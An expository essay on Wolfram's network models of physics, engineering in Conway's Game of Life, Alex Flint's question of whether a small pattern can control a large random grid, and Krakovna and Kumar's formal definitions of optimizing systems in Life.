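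However, the rule doesn't completely determine what happens. At step 2, we matched $y$ with 2 and $z$ with 4. If we had matched them the other way round, the result would have contained {1,4} instead of {1,2}. Elements 4 and 5 would then each have three incoming links, whereas in the version above only element 5 does. Such choices don't arise in a cellular automaton, because all its cells update at once. A network has no equally natural schedule, so Wolfram needs either a reason why the choices don't matter or a theory that includes all of them.

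### When the order doesn't matter

Strings of letters show the problem more simply. Take the rule AB → BA, which swaps an A with a B on its right, and start with ABAB. Either pair can go first:

```
            BAAB
          ↗      ↘
     ABAB          BABA → BBAA
          ↘      ↗
            ABBA
```

This diagram is a multiway graph. Its points are states, and its paths are all the histories that the rule allows.

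The causal graph records individual applications of the rule, called events, rather than states. An arrow leads from one event to another if the later event uses something the earlier one produced. This example has three events: the left swap, the right swap and the final swap in the middle. The middle swap uses the A that the left swap moved and the B that the right swap moved, so an arrow leads to it from each of them, whichever happens first. A rule is causally invariant if every possible order of updates eventually gives the same causal graph.

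Causal invariance requires more than all histories leading to the same state. With the rules A → B, A → C and C → B, the letter A always ends up as B, but one history has a single event and another has two. A rule whose possible matches never overlap guarantees causal invariance. Two copies of AB can't share a letter, for example, but the matches in Wolfram's hypergraph rule can share a link.

### From causal graphs to special relativity

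Anyone who lives in such a world is part of the network. Wolfram argues that these observers can know an update has happened only if it leads to an update in themselves, so they can observe only the causal graph. To describe their world moment by moment, they divide the graph into layers of events that don't influence each other. Different ways of dividing the graph correspond to different updating orders, and Wolfram identifies these divisions with the reference frames of moving observers. In the example above, one observer may think that the left swap came first and another that the right one did, but both agree that the middle swap came last. Likewise, in special relativity, observers can disagree about the order of distant events but never about the order of cause and effect.

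*Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (Gorard, 2020) turns this into a formal derivation. Gorard argues that causal invariance is equivalent to a discrete form of general covariance, the principle that the laws of physics take the same form in every frame of reference. He needs two further assumptions to derive special relativity from this. He places the events on a lattice version of relativity's space-time, in which one event can influence another only if a signal no faster than light could connect them. He also makes the speed of light constant by definition, by the length he assigns to each causal link.

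Causal invariance alone can't produce special relativity, because Life is causally invariant too, yet it has a state of rest and its speed limits depend on direction. If each cell in Life computes its next state as soon as its neighbours have reached the same step, without waiting for the rest of the grid, the cells can update in many different orders, but the causal graph is always the same.

The question is therefore whether a network's causal graph looks like relativistic space-time on large scales. The randomly sprinkled points of causal set theory do, but only because each event has infinitely many direct predecessors. In a rewriting network, a single earlier event produced each relation, so an event can't have more direct predecessors than the rule has relations on its left side. With the rule above, the maximum is two. A network therefore can't imitate a random sprinkling, and Wolfram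 and Gorard need another way to hide the state of rest. Gorard's derivation assumes that there is one but doesn't provide it.

### From curvature to Einstein's equations

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space-time, and a network can be curved too. In a curved space with $n$ dimensions, the number of nodes within $r$ steps is approximately

$$N(r) = a\,r^n\left(1 - \frac{R}{6(n+2)}\,r^2\right),$$

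where $a$ is a constant and $R$ measures the curvature. The formula also holds for ordinary curved surfaces. A circle on the Earth's surface with a radius of 1,000 km, for example, encloses about 0.2% less area than a flat one. Replacing some of the hexagons in a honeycomb with pentagons has the same effect, as on a football, while heptagons curve the surface the other way. Gorard counts events in a causal graph in a similar way to define the curvature of space-time.

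His route to Einstein's equations takes four things for granted:

- The rule is causally invariant.
- The dimension of the causal graph settles down to a fixed, finite number.
- The updates are random enough for averages over many events to make sense.
- The graph approaches a smooth space-time as it grows.

Gorard then adds up the curvature over the whole graph. In the smooth limit, this total is a quantity that physicists already use to derive general relativity. They require that it stay the same, to a first approximation, under any small change in the geometry, which gives Einstein's equations for empty space:

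$$R_{ab} - \tfrac12 R\,g_{ab} = 0.$$

Here $R_{ab}$ describes the curvature in different directions, and $g_{ab}$ describes distances and times. According to Gorard, the requirement follows from the fixed dimension. This step is doubtful because a fixed dimension limits how the total can change as one graph grows, whereas the requirement concerns how the total would differ if the graph had a slightly different shape.

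Even if every step holds, the derivation doesn't explain why space has three dimensions, and it allows any value for the cosmological constant, which affects how fast the universe expands. Gorard follows Wolfram's suggestion that particles are tangles in the network, made of links that can't be drawn flat without crossings. A tangle can persist if the rule never creates or removes such crossings, except when two tangles annihilate each other. This would give particles a conserved quantity resembling electric charge, but nobody has matched a tangle to an electron.

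*Non-Vacuum Solutions, Gravitational Collapse and Discrete Singularity Theorems in Wolfram Model Systems* (2023) mentions a "somewhat complex" procedure for constructing rules that provably satisfy Einstein's equations in the smooth limit. Such rules would show that networks can reproduce gravity, but because they are built to satisfy Einstein's equations, they wouldn't explain why nature obeys them.

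### Aaronson's argument

In 2002, Wolfram wanted a single deterministic history, and he knew that Bell's theorem was an obstacle. He suggested that when two particles collide, a few links continue to connect them after they have moved far apart. Because these "threads" bypass ordinary space, they could produce the correlations that Bell's theorem forbids in a local world.

Aaronson showed that threads don't help if the rule is also causally invariant and the world has no preferred frame. He used the game in which Alice and Bob can win at most 75% of the runs with local hidden variables, but about 85% with entangled particles. If Alice and Bob are far enough apart, in some frames Alice gets her result before anything happens at Bob's station. Some updating order must therefore produce her result before it updates the part of the network that holds Bob's setting, so in that order her result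 can't depend on his setting. By causal invariance, she gets the same result in every other order, so her result never depends on his setting. By the same argument, his never depends on hers. However many threads connect them, each result depends only on that player's own setting and on what the two shared beforehand, so they can't win more than 75% of the runs.

Todd Rowland, an employee of Wolfram, replied that a single update might act on both ends of a thread at once, so neither measurement would come first in any order. Aaronson answered that this update would happen at one time in some frames and at two different times in others. The frames in which it happens at one time would be special, which relativity doesn't allow.

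The argument assumes that the settings are independent of everything else in the network. Superdeterminism could avoid the argument by denying this assumption, but it would face all the difficulties that 't Hooft faces. Without superdeterminism, Aaronson concluded, the rule must act on a probability distribution or a superposition of networks rather than on one definite network.

### The multiway version of quantum mechanics

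The 2020 project accepts something close to that conclusion. In *Some Quantum Mechanical Properties of the Wolfram Model*, Gorard deliberately drops causal invariance and treats the branches of the multiway graph like the parts of a superposition. Under the rules AB → A and BA → B, for example, the string ABA can become either AA, where no rule applies, or AB and then A, so the two histories never meet. An observer who adds the rule AA → A merges them again, which in Gorard's account corresponds to the collapse of a superposition into one outcome.

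Besides merging, quantum mechanics needs amplitudes that can cancel, but counting the paths to a state gives only positive numbers, which can't cancel. Gorard argues that, in the continuum limit, the geometry of the multiway graph becomes the geometry of the space of quantum states, and he then derives the Schrödinger equation. Everything distinctively quantum in this account depends on that limit. *Quantum Gates from Wolfram Model Multiway Rewriting Systems* (2025) extends this work to the basic operations of quantum computers.

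Gorard (2020) argues in *How can your models be consistent with Bell's theorem?* that events on different branches can influence each other. Events close together in the multiway graph may be far apart in space, so the theory is explicitly non-local. Gorard compares it to pilot-wave theory. This avoids Aaronson's argument, but the comparison is awkward because pilot-wave theory in its usual form needs a preferred frame. Gorard would have to show that influences between branches don't reintroduce a preferred frame.

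The project's arguments for relativity and quantum mechanics are also in tension, because the first requires causal invariance and the second requires its absence. Gorard reconciles them by letting observers restore causal invariance when they merge branches, so whether a world obeys relativity depends partly on how its observers describe it.

### The search for a rule

When Wolfram launched the project in April 2020, he wrote that he had a framework but that "now we need to finish the job" (Synced, 2020). As of late 2026, he has not presented a rule that reproduces our universe.

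Many rules are candidates for our universe. Wolfram counts 40,405 that, like the example above, turn two connected two-element relations into four. If the relations have three elements each, more than 79 million rules turn two into three. Some are easy to rule out, because their networks stop changing or have infinitely many dimensions. The rest are hard to test. Wolfram estimates that our universe may have gone through $10^{500}$ steps, according to Science News' *Stephen Wolfram's hypergraph project aims for a fundamental theory of physics*. If the rule is irreducible, no computer will come close to simulating that many steps.

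Single Lunch's *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020) objects that a model of this kind consists entirely of free parameters, so it could do no better than a neural network trained on the same observations. This objection is weak against very short rules. Choosing one of 40,405 rules takes about 15 bits, less than it takes to write down one particle's mass to six digits. If such a rule gave the correct masses of all known particles, fitting could not explain the match. The objection is stronger against the other choices, such as which tangles count as electrons, how to take the smooth limit and what an observer can do, because someone free to adjust all of these after seeing the data can explain almost anything.

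The project has produced few predictions so far. Wolfram has suggested that the early universe may have created large numbers of extremely small particles, which he calls oligons. Gorard has predicted that quantum computers, suitably described, can't efficiently solve any problem that classical computers can't. This would mean there is a fast classical way to factor large numbers. Mathematicians could test this bold claim, but they wouldn't learn from the result whether space is a network.

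### The ruliad and its observers

Wolfram has since moved from looking for one special rule to considering the result of applying every possible rule in every possible way and merging identical states. *Ruliology* (Rickles, Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla, 2023) describes this object, the ruliad, as "the entangled limit of all possible computations". There is only one ruliad, so Wolfram has to explain why we find the particular laws that we do, rather than why the universe follows one rule and not another.

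Wolfram argues that the laws of physics come from the kind of observers we are. In the essay *Observer Theory* (December 2023), he says that to observe is to treat many different states as the same. A pressure gauge, for example, gives the same reading for countless arrangements of gas molecules. We have limited computing power and believe that we persist through time. Wolfram holds that any observer inside the ruliad with these two features must find general relativity, quantum mechanics and the growth of entropy.

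Wolfram has kept extending the idea. In a February 2026 essay on metaphysics, *What Ultimately Is There?*, he wrote that "the ruliad is everything there ultimately is" (quoted in Shelton, 2026, *Wolfram's Ruliad Needs an Observer It Cannot Contain*). His book *What Is Consciousness?*, from the same year, treats consciousness as a consequence of observers' limits. In October, *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026) applied computational irreducibility to evolution and the forms of living things.

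Shelton objects that the ruliad still needs an observer. Wolfram can answer that observers are computations inside the ruliad, but this leads to a harder problem. The ruliad contains every possible run of Life. Since Life is universal, some of those runs contain machines that have limited computing power, remember their past and regard themselves as persisting. If Wolfram's two conditions were enough, these observers would also have to find relativity and quantum mechanics, in a world that has a state of rest and constantly loses information. He could reply that they are not enough like us, but he would then have to say which further property excludes them, and that property might already contain the physics he wants to derive.

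A theorem could settle this. It would need an exact definition of an observer with limited computing power and a belief in its own persistence, and a proof that no such observer could find laws like Life's. A proof that a broad class of simple rules leads to a smooth, relativistic space-time, without assuming that the smooth limit exists, would also be strong evidence for the network approach.

Experiments could provide evidence too, but only if the theory predicts specific numbers. The proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, and physicists have measured this ratio to more than ten digits. If one of the 40,405 short rules gave the ratio to ten digits, with both particles defined in advance, the chance of a coincidence would be about four in a million. Gorard also considers spaces whose dimension varies from place to place, and small corrections to Einstein's equations. If he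 could calculate the size of either effect, astronomers would know what to look for and how precise a null result must be to count against the theory.

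## What can be built in Life, and whether a small pattern could control a large world

People have built machines in Life for more than fifty years, though nobody proposes it as a theory of physics. Their work lets us ask how much of its surroundings a small machine could control in a world whose laws are completely known.

### Computing with gliders

A stream of gliders can carry bits, with a glider representing 1 and an empty place in the stream representing 0. Gosper's gun emits a glider every 30 steps, so the gliders in its stream are 7.5 cells apart along the diagonal. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other and leave nothing behind. With other timings they may leave a block or other debris, so every logic gate built from these collisions depends on exact positions.

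For a NOT gate, the input stream crosses the path of a gun. An input glider destroys the gun's glider, and an empty place lets it through, so beyond the crossing the gun's path carries the opposite of the input. For an AND gate, the gun's path crosses input A first and then input B, and ends at an eater:

| A | B | At the crossing with A | At the crossing with B | Output on B's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
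| 0 | 0 | Gun's glider passes | Gun's glider passes and hits the eater | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Gun's glider passes | Gun's glider and B destroy each other | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Gun's glider and A destroy each other | Nothing arrives | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Gun's glider and A destroy each other | B passes | 1 |

NOT and AND gates can together compute any logical function, but a universal computer also needs unlimited memory. A pattern confined to a fixed area must eventually repeat itself, and Kun (2011) points out that a system in which every computation eventually stops can't be universal. In Conway's proof, published in 1982, the computer stores a number as its distance from a block. One formation of gliders pushes the block further away, and another pulls it back.

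In 2000 Paul Rendell completed a Life pattern that works directly as a Turing machine, which reads a tape one symbol at a time. For each combination of symbol and current state, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Rendell stored the table in a rectangular array of memory cells, with a row for each state and a column for each symbol. Two signals select the row and column, and the memory cell where they cross sends out gliders that encode the new state, the new symbol and the direction. Two stacks hold the tape on either side of the reading position. To move right, the machine puts the symbol it has just written on top of the left stack and takes the next one from the right stack. Each cycle of the machine takes 11,040 steps of Life. Rendell's first machine had three states, three symbols and a short tape. He later built a universal one, which he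 described in a 2011 paper, and added machinery that keeps extending the stacks.

### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann wanted a machine that could build as well as compute. His universal constructor reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever machine they describe. It can copy itself by using its own tape twice. It first follows the instructions to build a new constructor without a tape, then copies the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and gives the copy to the new constructor. Because the tape is copied separately, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions to follow and as a sequence to copy.

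In Life, a constructor fires gliders one at a time at a block. Each collision moves the block or turns it into something else, and the next glider arrives only after the debris has settled. Enough gliders can turn the block into an arrangement of small objects. A final glider then starts a chain reaction in which these objects release new gliders from several directions, timed so that they collide to form the product. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains that this slow method can build anything that gliders arriving from all directions can build.

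Paul Chapman built a prototype of a universal constructor in 2004. In 2010 Andrew Wade used similar parts in Gemini, a spaceship that builds a new copy of itself 5,120 cells away along one axis and 1,024 along the other, and destroys the old one. This takes about 34 million steps. In 2013 Dave Greene completed the first Life pattern that copies itself together with its tape.

Constructors can also recreate Life inside Life. Ghassaei (2020) describes a machine that emulates a single Life cell, and a large array of these machines runs Life on a larger scale. The array has to be in place from the start. Adam Goucher removed this requirement in 2018 with a machine that builds copies of itself wherever the larger-scale world should have a live cell and leaves empty space where it should have a dead one.

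A more recent spaceship begins as a single line of cells. According to LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship*, the forum user Hippo.69 completed it on 1 December 2025, after nine years of work by several people. A reaction burns along a row of blinkers, and the spacing of the blinkers determines which spaceships the reaction produces. These ships build a tape reader, which reads a longer row of blinkers and builds a universal constructor. The constructor then rebuilds the original line somewhere else. A second version followed five weeks later. It is less than a quarter as long and repeats every 28,409,785,756 steps, according to LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship 2*.

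### Fifteen gliders are enough

Fifteen gliders in an otherwise empty grid can build any pattern that gliders can build at all. There are infinitely many such patterns, so the distances between the gliders, not their number, determine which one they build.

To read a distance, the design sends a signal back and forth between a machine and an object that approaches from far away. Suppose the object is $D$ cells away and moves diagonally at $c/12$, a third of the speed of a glider. A glider from the machine meets it after

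$$\frac{D}{\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{12}} = 3D$$

steps, and a glider sent back needs another $3D$ steps. In these $6D$ steps the object has moved $D/2$ cells, so the distance has halved. The signal that comes back also depends on whether the distance, measured in suitable units, was even or odd. The machine records 0 or 1 accordingly, rounds down and repeats the process. A distance of 13 units, for example, gives 1 and leaves 6, which gives 0 and leaves 3, which gives 1 and leaves 1, which gives a final 1. In this way a distance of about $2^n$ units holds $n$ bits, and the machine treats the bits as building instructions. Life builders call the design the reverse caber tosser.

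The idea began as a joke in 2015, when a forum user claimed to have intercepted secret messages from MIT about a way to build a huge spaceship with 386 gliders. Nobody believed the story, but Goucher realised that such a thing might be possible if the distance to the last glider encoded the blueprint. The first design, in 2018, needed 329 gliders. In 2020, Daniel Vargas reduced the number to 17 by replacing most of the machinery with four "switch engines", which fire gliders ahead of them as they travel and leave debris behind. Dave Greene's *Current RCT Technology, Part 1* put the number at 16 in April 2022, and it fell to 15 later that year. In September 2026, LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis* still gave 15 as the best known upper bound.

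Most of the effort goes into building tools and cleaning up. The first complete example builds a decimal counter, an old Life pattern that displays numbers. Its blueprint has about 1.67 million bits, of which only 58,173 build the counter. About 1.27 million build a more efficient constructor, about 193,000 build another one that reads stored instructions, and about 142,000 clear away the machinery and the switch engines' trails. The method for clearing a trail doesn't depend on its length. The constructor builds spaceships that delete the debris as they fly along the trail, and absorbers at the far end that destroy the spaceships.

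The starting distance in cells is a number with more than 500,000 digits, so no computer can run the pattern as designed. In the demonstration, distances supply only 28 bits, and streams of spaceships supply the rest. The separate parts run in a simulator, so there is little doubt that the full version would work.

Gliders can't build every stable object. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* describes a finite patch, also found by Salo and Törmä, that can occur at one step only if it was already in the same place at the step before, so it must have existed since the beginning. With some extra live cells around it, the patch never changes, which makes it part of a stable object that can't be built. The smallest known example has 154 live cells, according to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*.

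### Flint's control question

The 15 gliders need empty space, and a single block in the wrong place could ruin the construction. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint asked what a pattern could achieve without empty space around it. He imagined a grid with $10^{30}$ cells on each side. We choose the starting state of one corner, a square with $10^{20}$ cells on each side, without seeing the other cells, which are each live or dead at random. The control question is whether we can set up the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after $10^{60}$ steps.

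The corner covers only one part in $10^{20}$ of the grid. An effect moving at the speed of light could cross the grid in $10^{30}$ steps, so there is plenty of time to reach every part of it. But the grid has $10^{60}$ cells, which leaves one step per cell. A single machine that dealt with one cell after another would run out of time, so the pattern would have to multiply or work on many cells at once.

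The answer to the question as first stated is trivially no. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the random cells might contain a copy of our corner in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees, with empty space in between. Life treats all directions of the grid alike, so the whole grid would keep this symmetry forever and could never become a smiley face, which doesn't have it. Charlie Steiner added that the random region might contain a rival pattern that would draw a frowning face. Flint therefore asks for success in at least 99% of random surroundings (or 1%, in the essay's appendix).

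Rivals should be very rare. A given pattern of $n$ cells appears at a given place with probability $2^{-n}$, so we can expect to find it somewhere in a random grid of $A$ cells if $n$ is less than $\log_2 A$. Oscar Cunningham, a mathematician and Life enthusiast, applied this argument to a grid even larger than Flint's. In Flint's grid, the limit is about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 square, which is far too small for an intelligent machine. If the smallest such machine needed a billion cells, the grid would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ cells before one was likely to appear by chance.

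The target also needs restrictions. Some configurations are Gardens of Eden, which no earlier configuration can produce. For any given surroundings, almost every final configuration is unreachable, because the corner has only $2^{10^{40}}$ possible settings while the grid has $2^{10^{60}}$ configurations. Flint asks only for a configuration close to the target, and for a target with a short description, such as a smiley face.

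Flint suggests that one way to succeed would be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors, a model of its surroundings and the ability to act on them. He then proposes that this may be the only way. His AI hypothesis is that any pattern that ends up controlling a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that are "recognizably AI-like". He counts only patterns that could arrange their surroundings into any simple shape, which excludes things like an exploding star that merely affect a large region.

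If the hypothesis is true, we could define AI by its influence instead of its intelligence. Definitions of intelligence usually assume that an agent receives observations and chooses actions, but nothing in a Life grid is labelled as an observation or an action. Influence is easier to define, because we can change one corner of the grid and see what happens to the rest. Flint also thinks that whether a world allows such patterns is a basic fact about its physics, just as the possibility of chain reactions is a basic fact about nuclear physics.

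### Why ash is hard to clear

A random Life grid soon settles into ash, a scattering of blocks, blinkers and other small objects. Shintyakov (2008) reports in *Ash* that the density of live cells in large fields of ash is close to 2.8%, almost regardless of the starting density. Any pattern meant to draw a smiley face has to remove this ash or build around it.

Most Life machines are too fragile to do this. The computers described above stop working if almost any one of their cells changes. An eater can protect a machine, but only against gliders from certain directions. *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* points out that a machine would also have to take down its wall of eaters to expand. No machine can detect a glider before it arrives, because no signal travels diagonally through empty space faster than a glider.

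Examining the ash is just as difficult. A machine can detect what is in front of it only by firing something at it and waiting for what comes back. If the shot hits a block, the collision may start a reaction that spreads through nearby objects, leaves new ash in unpredictable places and sends stray gliders back at the machine. The reaction would also make whatever the machine had detected out of date.

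In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a user called itaibn tested how well gliders can clear a path through ash by firing them down a single diagonal lane. The gliders cleared up to 10,000 cells when fired every 200 or 1,000 steps, but seemed to fail when fired every 30 or 100. At one glider every 200 steps, clearing each further cell took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. Sometimes the gliders fed a "crystal", a regular structure that grows back towards the glider gun, though the surrounding debris usually broke it up. Eaters and similar objects in the ash were more of a problem because they can absorb a regular stream of gliders indefinitely.

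A path one glider wide is of little use to a constructor, and wider paths have proved much harder to make. In the same thread, itaibn alternated gliders between two neighbouring lanes, which seemed to work until further tests in January 2015 showed that it didn't. Cunningham later fired gliders along 20 adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it created. Instead, the collisions added ash, and a "stalagmite" of it grew towards the source.

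Greene had sketched a more careful method in 2009, in reply to Shintyakov. A machine behind a shield of blocks would test the nearby space one cell at a time, using a reaction that destroys the most common objects. If the cell was empty, the reaction would send back a glider as an all-clear signal. If no signal came back, the machine would start again from the first cell, in case the test had made a new mess. Greene saw that some object would eventually absorb the test reaction without changing, which would trap the machine in an endless loop, so the machine would also need other reactions to try. No method could be foolproof, because a suitable arrangement of debris could send back a false all-clear signal.

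The method doesn't have to be foolproof, though. Suppose each machine tries to build two copies of itself and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The population grows on average if $p$ is more than ½, which is also the threshold that Greene gives. If all attempts are independent, a family that starts from one machine dies out with probability

$$q = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2.$$

With $p = 0.6$ this is 44%, and if the corner contains six such machines, the chance that all six families die out is less than 1%. In practice the failures would not be independent, because a machine that blows up can destroy its neighbours. But the calculation shows that a design with modest reliability could meet Flint's standard of 99%, at least for spreading across the grid.

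Speed is less of a concern. At 4,000 steps per cell, a narrow path could cross the whole grid in about $4 \times 10^{33}$ steps, a tiny fraction of the time available.

Flint's essay appeared in May 2021, and Greene later reported "a really significant amount of progress". He referred to experiments from October 2021 and thought that a space-cleaning mechanism might be surprisingly reliable, perhaps enough to draw the smiley face in more than 99% of cases, though he said the technology was not entirely proven. Nobody appears to have published a complete machine that clears ash and copies itself into the cleared space, so the control question remains open as of late 2026.

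### Whether control takes intelligence

The experiments suggest that if control is possible in Life, it may not require much intelligence in the pattern itself. The user itaibn0 made this argument in reply to Flint. He distinguishes outer intelligence, the ingenuity used to design a machine, from inner intelligence, the machine's ability to handle new situations. Designing an ash cleaner may take a lot of outer intelligence. But ash is statistically the same everywhere, so once someone finds a working method, the machine can repeat it across the whole grid.

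Another commenter, Gurkenglas, outlined such a machine. It would build walls, repeatedly flood the ash beyond them with gliders until only a few kinds of object remained, and then remove each kind by a fixed procedure, which Gurkenglas compared to the programmed responses of video game characters. The plan depends on walls that can withstand anything and ships that can identify objects without causing new explosions, and nobody has built either.

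Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging the cosmos would seem to require something like an AI. According to itaibn0, matter is spread evenly only on the largest scales. At smaller scales there are stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can handle this variety. Random Life has little structure between the small objects in the ash and the uniform whole. This seems right, so we would learn little from even a complete success in Life about how much intelligence control requires in a more varied world.

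Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the random surroundings, which Flint presents as the reason for building an AI, would damage an AI just as easily as a simpler machine. Anyone who could build an AI that survived there could probably also build a much simpler machine that draws the face. Ngo added that bacteria and trees started small and transformed the Earth without anything we would call AI.

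Flint accepted the examples. He sees no difference in kind between bacteria, trees, humans and future AIs in this respect, and he nearly called his proposal the "life hypothesis". Ngo answered that some of these are intelligent and others aren't, and that Flint was using a highly non-standard definition of AI. Flint replied that engineers would happily call a robot an AI if it could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium. This broad definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but the hypothesis then no longer implies that control requires intelligence.

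Flint's requirement that the pattern could produce any simple shape excludes bacteria, because nobody can instruct them to draw a chosen shape such as a smiley face, but it doesn't exclude a self-copying machine with a picture on its tape. Greene's cleaner would be a good test case. It has a primitive form of perception, since it waits for the all-clear signal and acts on the result, but it has no model of the world and makes no plans. If it worked, the hypothesis would be false in Life under any ordinary meaning of "cognition".

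Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, suggested a harder version of the problem. In Flint's version, the designer knows the rule and the statistics of the surroundings and can prepare for them. In Kosoy's, the pattern would have to discover the rule itself or find regularities in the starting configuration. For example, the cells outside the corner could be the output of a randomly chosen program, with short programs more likely than long ones. A fixed cleaning procedure would then fail in many worlds, and a pattern that could learn would have an advantage. This is a better test of whether control takes intelligence, although choosing surroundings that reward learning determines much of the answer.

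### What changes in a reversible world

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected to the choice of Life. Our physics is reversible and conserves energy, mass and momentum, which limits what any machine can control. In a reversible world, he wrote, Flint's task is impossible on average, and a pattern can succeed only if its surroundings are special in some way, such as sparse.

Giving Flint's grid a reversible rule shows how severe the limit is. Suppose we fix the corner and let the other cells be random. Because the rule is reversible, different surroundings lead to different final configurations, so all $10^{60} - 10^{40}$ bits of initial randomness remain at the end. Spread over $10^{60}$ cells, that averages at least $1 - 10^{-20}$ bits per cell. A cell that is live with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ can hold only about $1 - 2.9\,\varepsilon^2$ bits, so $\varepsilon$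 can be at most about $6 \times 10^{-11}$. The lines of the smiley face could therefore differ in density from the background by only about one part in ten billion, whatever pattern the corner held.

Life avoids this limit because it destroys information. A random grid starts with one bit per cell, but the ash it settles into, with 2.8% of cells alive, can't hold more than about 0.18 bits per cell. More than 80% of the information disappears before a machine does anything, and a cleaner can destroy the rest without having to store it elsewhere.

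In a reversible world, a machine has to move the disorder somewhere else. If only 1% of the surrounding cells are live, each cell holds about 0.08 bits of randomness, and a machine could in principle squeeze this randomness into a twelfth of the space and use the rest. But if the rule also conserves the number of live cells, as Margolus's billiard-ball rule does, this is impossible, because randomly scattered live cells are already as disordered as that number of live cells can be, like a gas that has spread evenly through a room. The machine then needs surroundings that are not yet in equilibrium, just as living things on Earth depend on the temperature difference between the Sun and space.

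A commenter called Ben described this as a choice between fuel and canvas. To bring one part of the world into a known state, a machine must scramble another part that was orderly. It can find this orderly material, its fuel, in its surroundings, but it usually can't use the same material as both fuel and canvas. A machine in our world therefore has to find, collect and defend fuel, whereas a glider gun in Life produces gliders forever without using any. Perception thus matters more in our world than in Life, which somewhat supports Flint's hypothesis, though bacteria find food without much cognition.

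A reversible automaton can still allow precise control. In 2014 Luke Schaeffer constructed a reversible automaton that is physically universal, meaning that the surroundings of any finite region can be arranged to carry out any desired transformation on it, whatever the region contains. This works because the surroundings are large and orderly and can absorb the region's disorder. In Flint's question, however, a tiny orderly region would have to control an enormous disorderly one.

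Measuring an object without destroying it is also unusually hard in Life. We can look at a rock safely because the light that bounces off it carries very little energy compared with what holds the rock together. In Life, the smallest signal, a glider, is about as big as the objects it hits, so nothing can probe them as gently. Flint suggests that this may be partly a matter of scale. A single photon can also disrupt a machine made of a few atoms, but our machines are far larger than that, while Life builders work with the smallest parts available. A Life machine with much larger and more redundant parts might survive collisions that would destroy today's designs, but nobody knows how to build one.

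The gap between computing and controlling probably exists in our world too. Life builders knew within about a year of Life's publication that it could support a universal computer, but half a century later they still don't know whether any machine can reliably clear the ash around it. A computer needs only a protected space in which its parts work as designed. To control its surroundings, it also needs ways to sense them, act on them and survive the consequences. Whether these exist depends on the physics and on what the surroundings contain.

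Christiano would prefer to study the control question in a simple world that, like ours, is reversible and has conservation laws. Cunningham suggested Critters, a reversible rule for blocks of two by two cells. A block with exactly two live cells stays as it is. In every other block, all four cells switch state, and a block that had three live cells also rotates by 180 degrees. Each step therefore swaps the numbers of live and dead cells, so the number of live cells is the same after every two steps. Critters has gliders and can support universal computers, but a self-copying machine in it would need a supply of food. Cunningham thinks this is one reason people have preferred to build in Life.

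## Defining optimization for patterns in Life

The control question assumes that we can recognise when a pattern is steering its surroundings. Flint had proposed a test for this a year earlier, in *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020). He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any starting point in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone kicks it halfway down. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

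Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing an estimate $x$ with $x - 0.004\,x(x^2-2)$. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 during the run, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate gradually returns to 1.414. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin, but the real basin is smaller. A starting value of −1 leads to $-\sqrt2$, and values beyond about ±22.4 grow without limit.

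Flint applies the test to the whole system, without first dividing it into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. He then asks how robust the system is, meaning how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the valley more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also makes the system retargetable, meaning that a tiny change gives it a different target. Flipping one sign in the robot's code might send the ball to the highest point instead.

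### Placing a pattern in a context

In 2021 the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar turned these ideas into definitions for Life. Only one thing ever happens in a deterministic world, so we have to define how to put a pattern elsewhere before we can meaningfully ask what it would do there.

They represent the agent as a pattern $p$ with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings as a context $c$, which is a configuration of the whole grid. Both are functions that assign 1 (live) or 0 (dead) to every cell $(i,j)$. A third function of this kind, the mask $m$, marks the cells that the pattern will take over. The instantiation of $p$ in $c$ is then

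$$c_m(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } m(i,j) = 1,\\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

By default, the mask covers the pattern's live cells and every cell that touches one. A block therefore replaces a four-by-four square of cells and always has a border of dead cells around it when placed.

A property $P$ is a set of configurations, such as all those that contain a glider. Write $c(p)$ for the instantiation with the default mask, and $\text{step}^n$ for $n$ steps of Life. A pattern $p$ is robust for $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if

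$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is an } n \ge 0 \text{ with } \text{step}^n(c(p)) \in P.$$

The basin of attraction of $p$ for $P$ is the largest $C$ for which this holds, which is the set of all contexts in which $p$ reaches the target. The definition doesn't require the grid to stay in $P$ afterwards, but it will if $P$ is stable, meaning that Life never leads from a configuration in $P$ to one outside it.

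In this scheme, a disturbance has to be part of the starting context, such as a glider that will hit the pattern 1,000 steps later. Nobody changes the grid from outside.

Finally, $p$ is retargetable for a set of goals $G = \{P_1, P_2, \dots\}$ if there is a single set of contexts $C$ such that, for each goal $P_i$, a small change to $p$ gives a pattern $p_i$ that is robust for $P_i$ within $C$. The control question is about a similar property on a huge scale, but it requires success in only most random contexts, not all.

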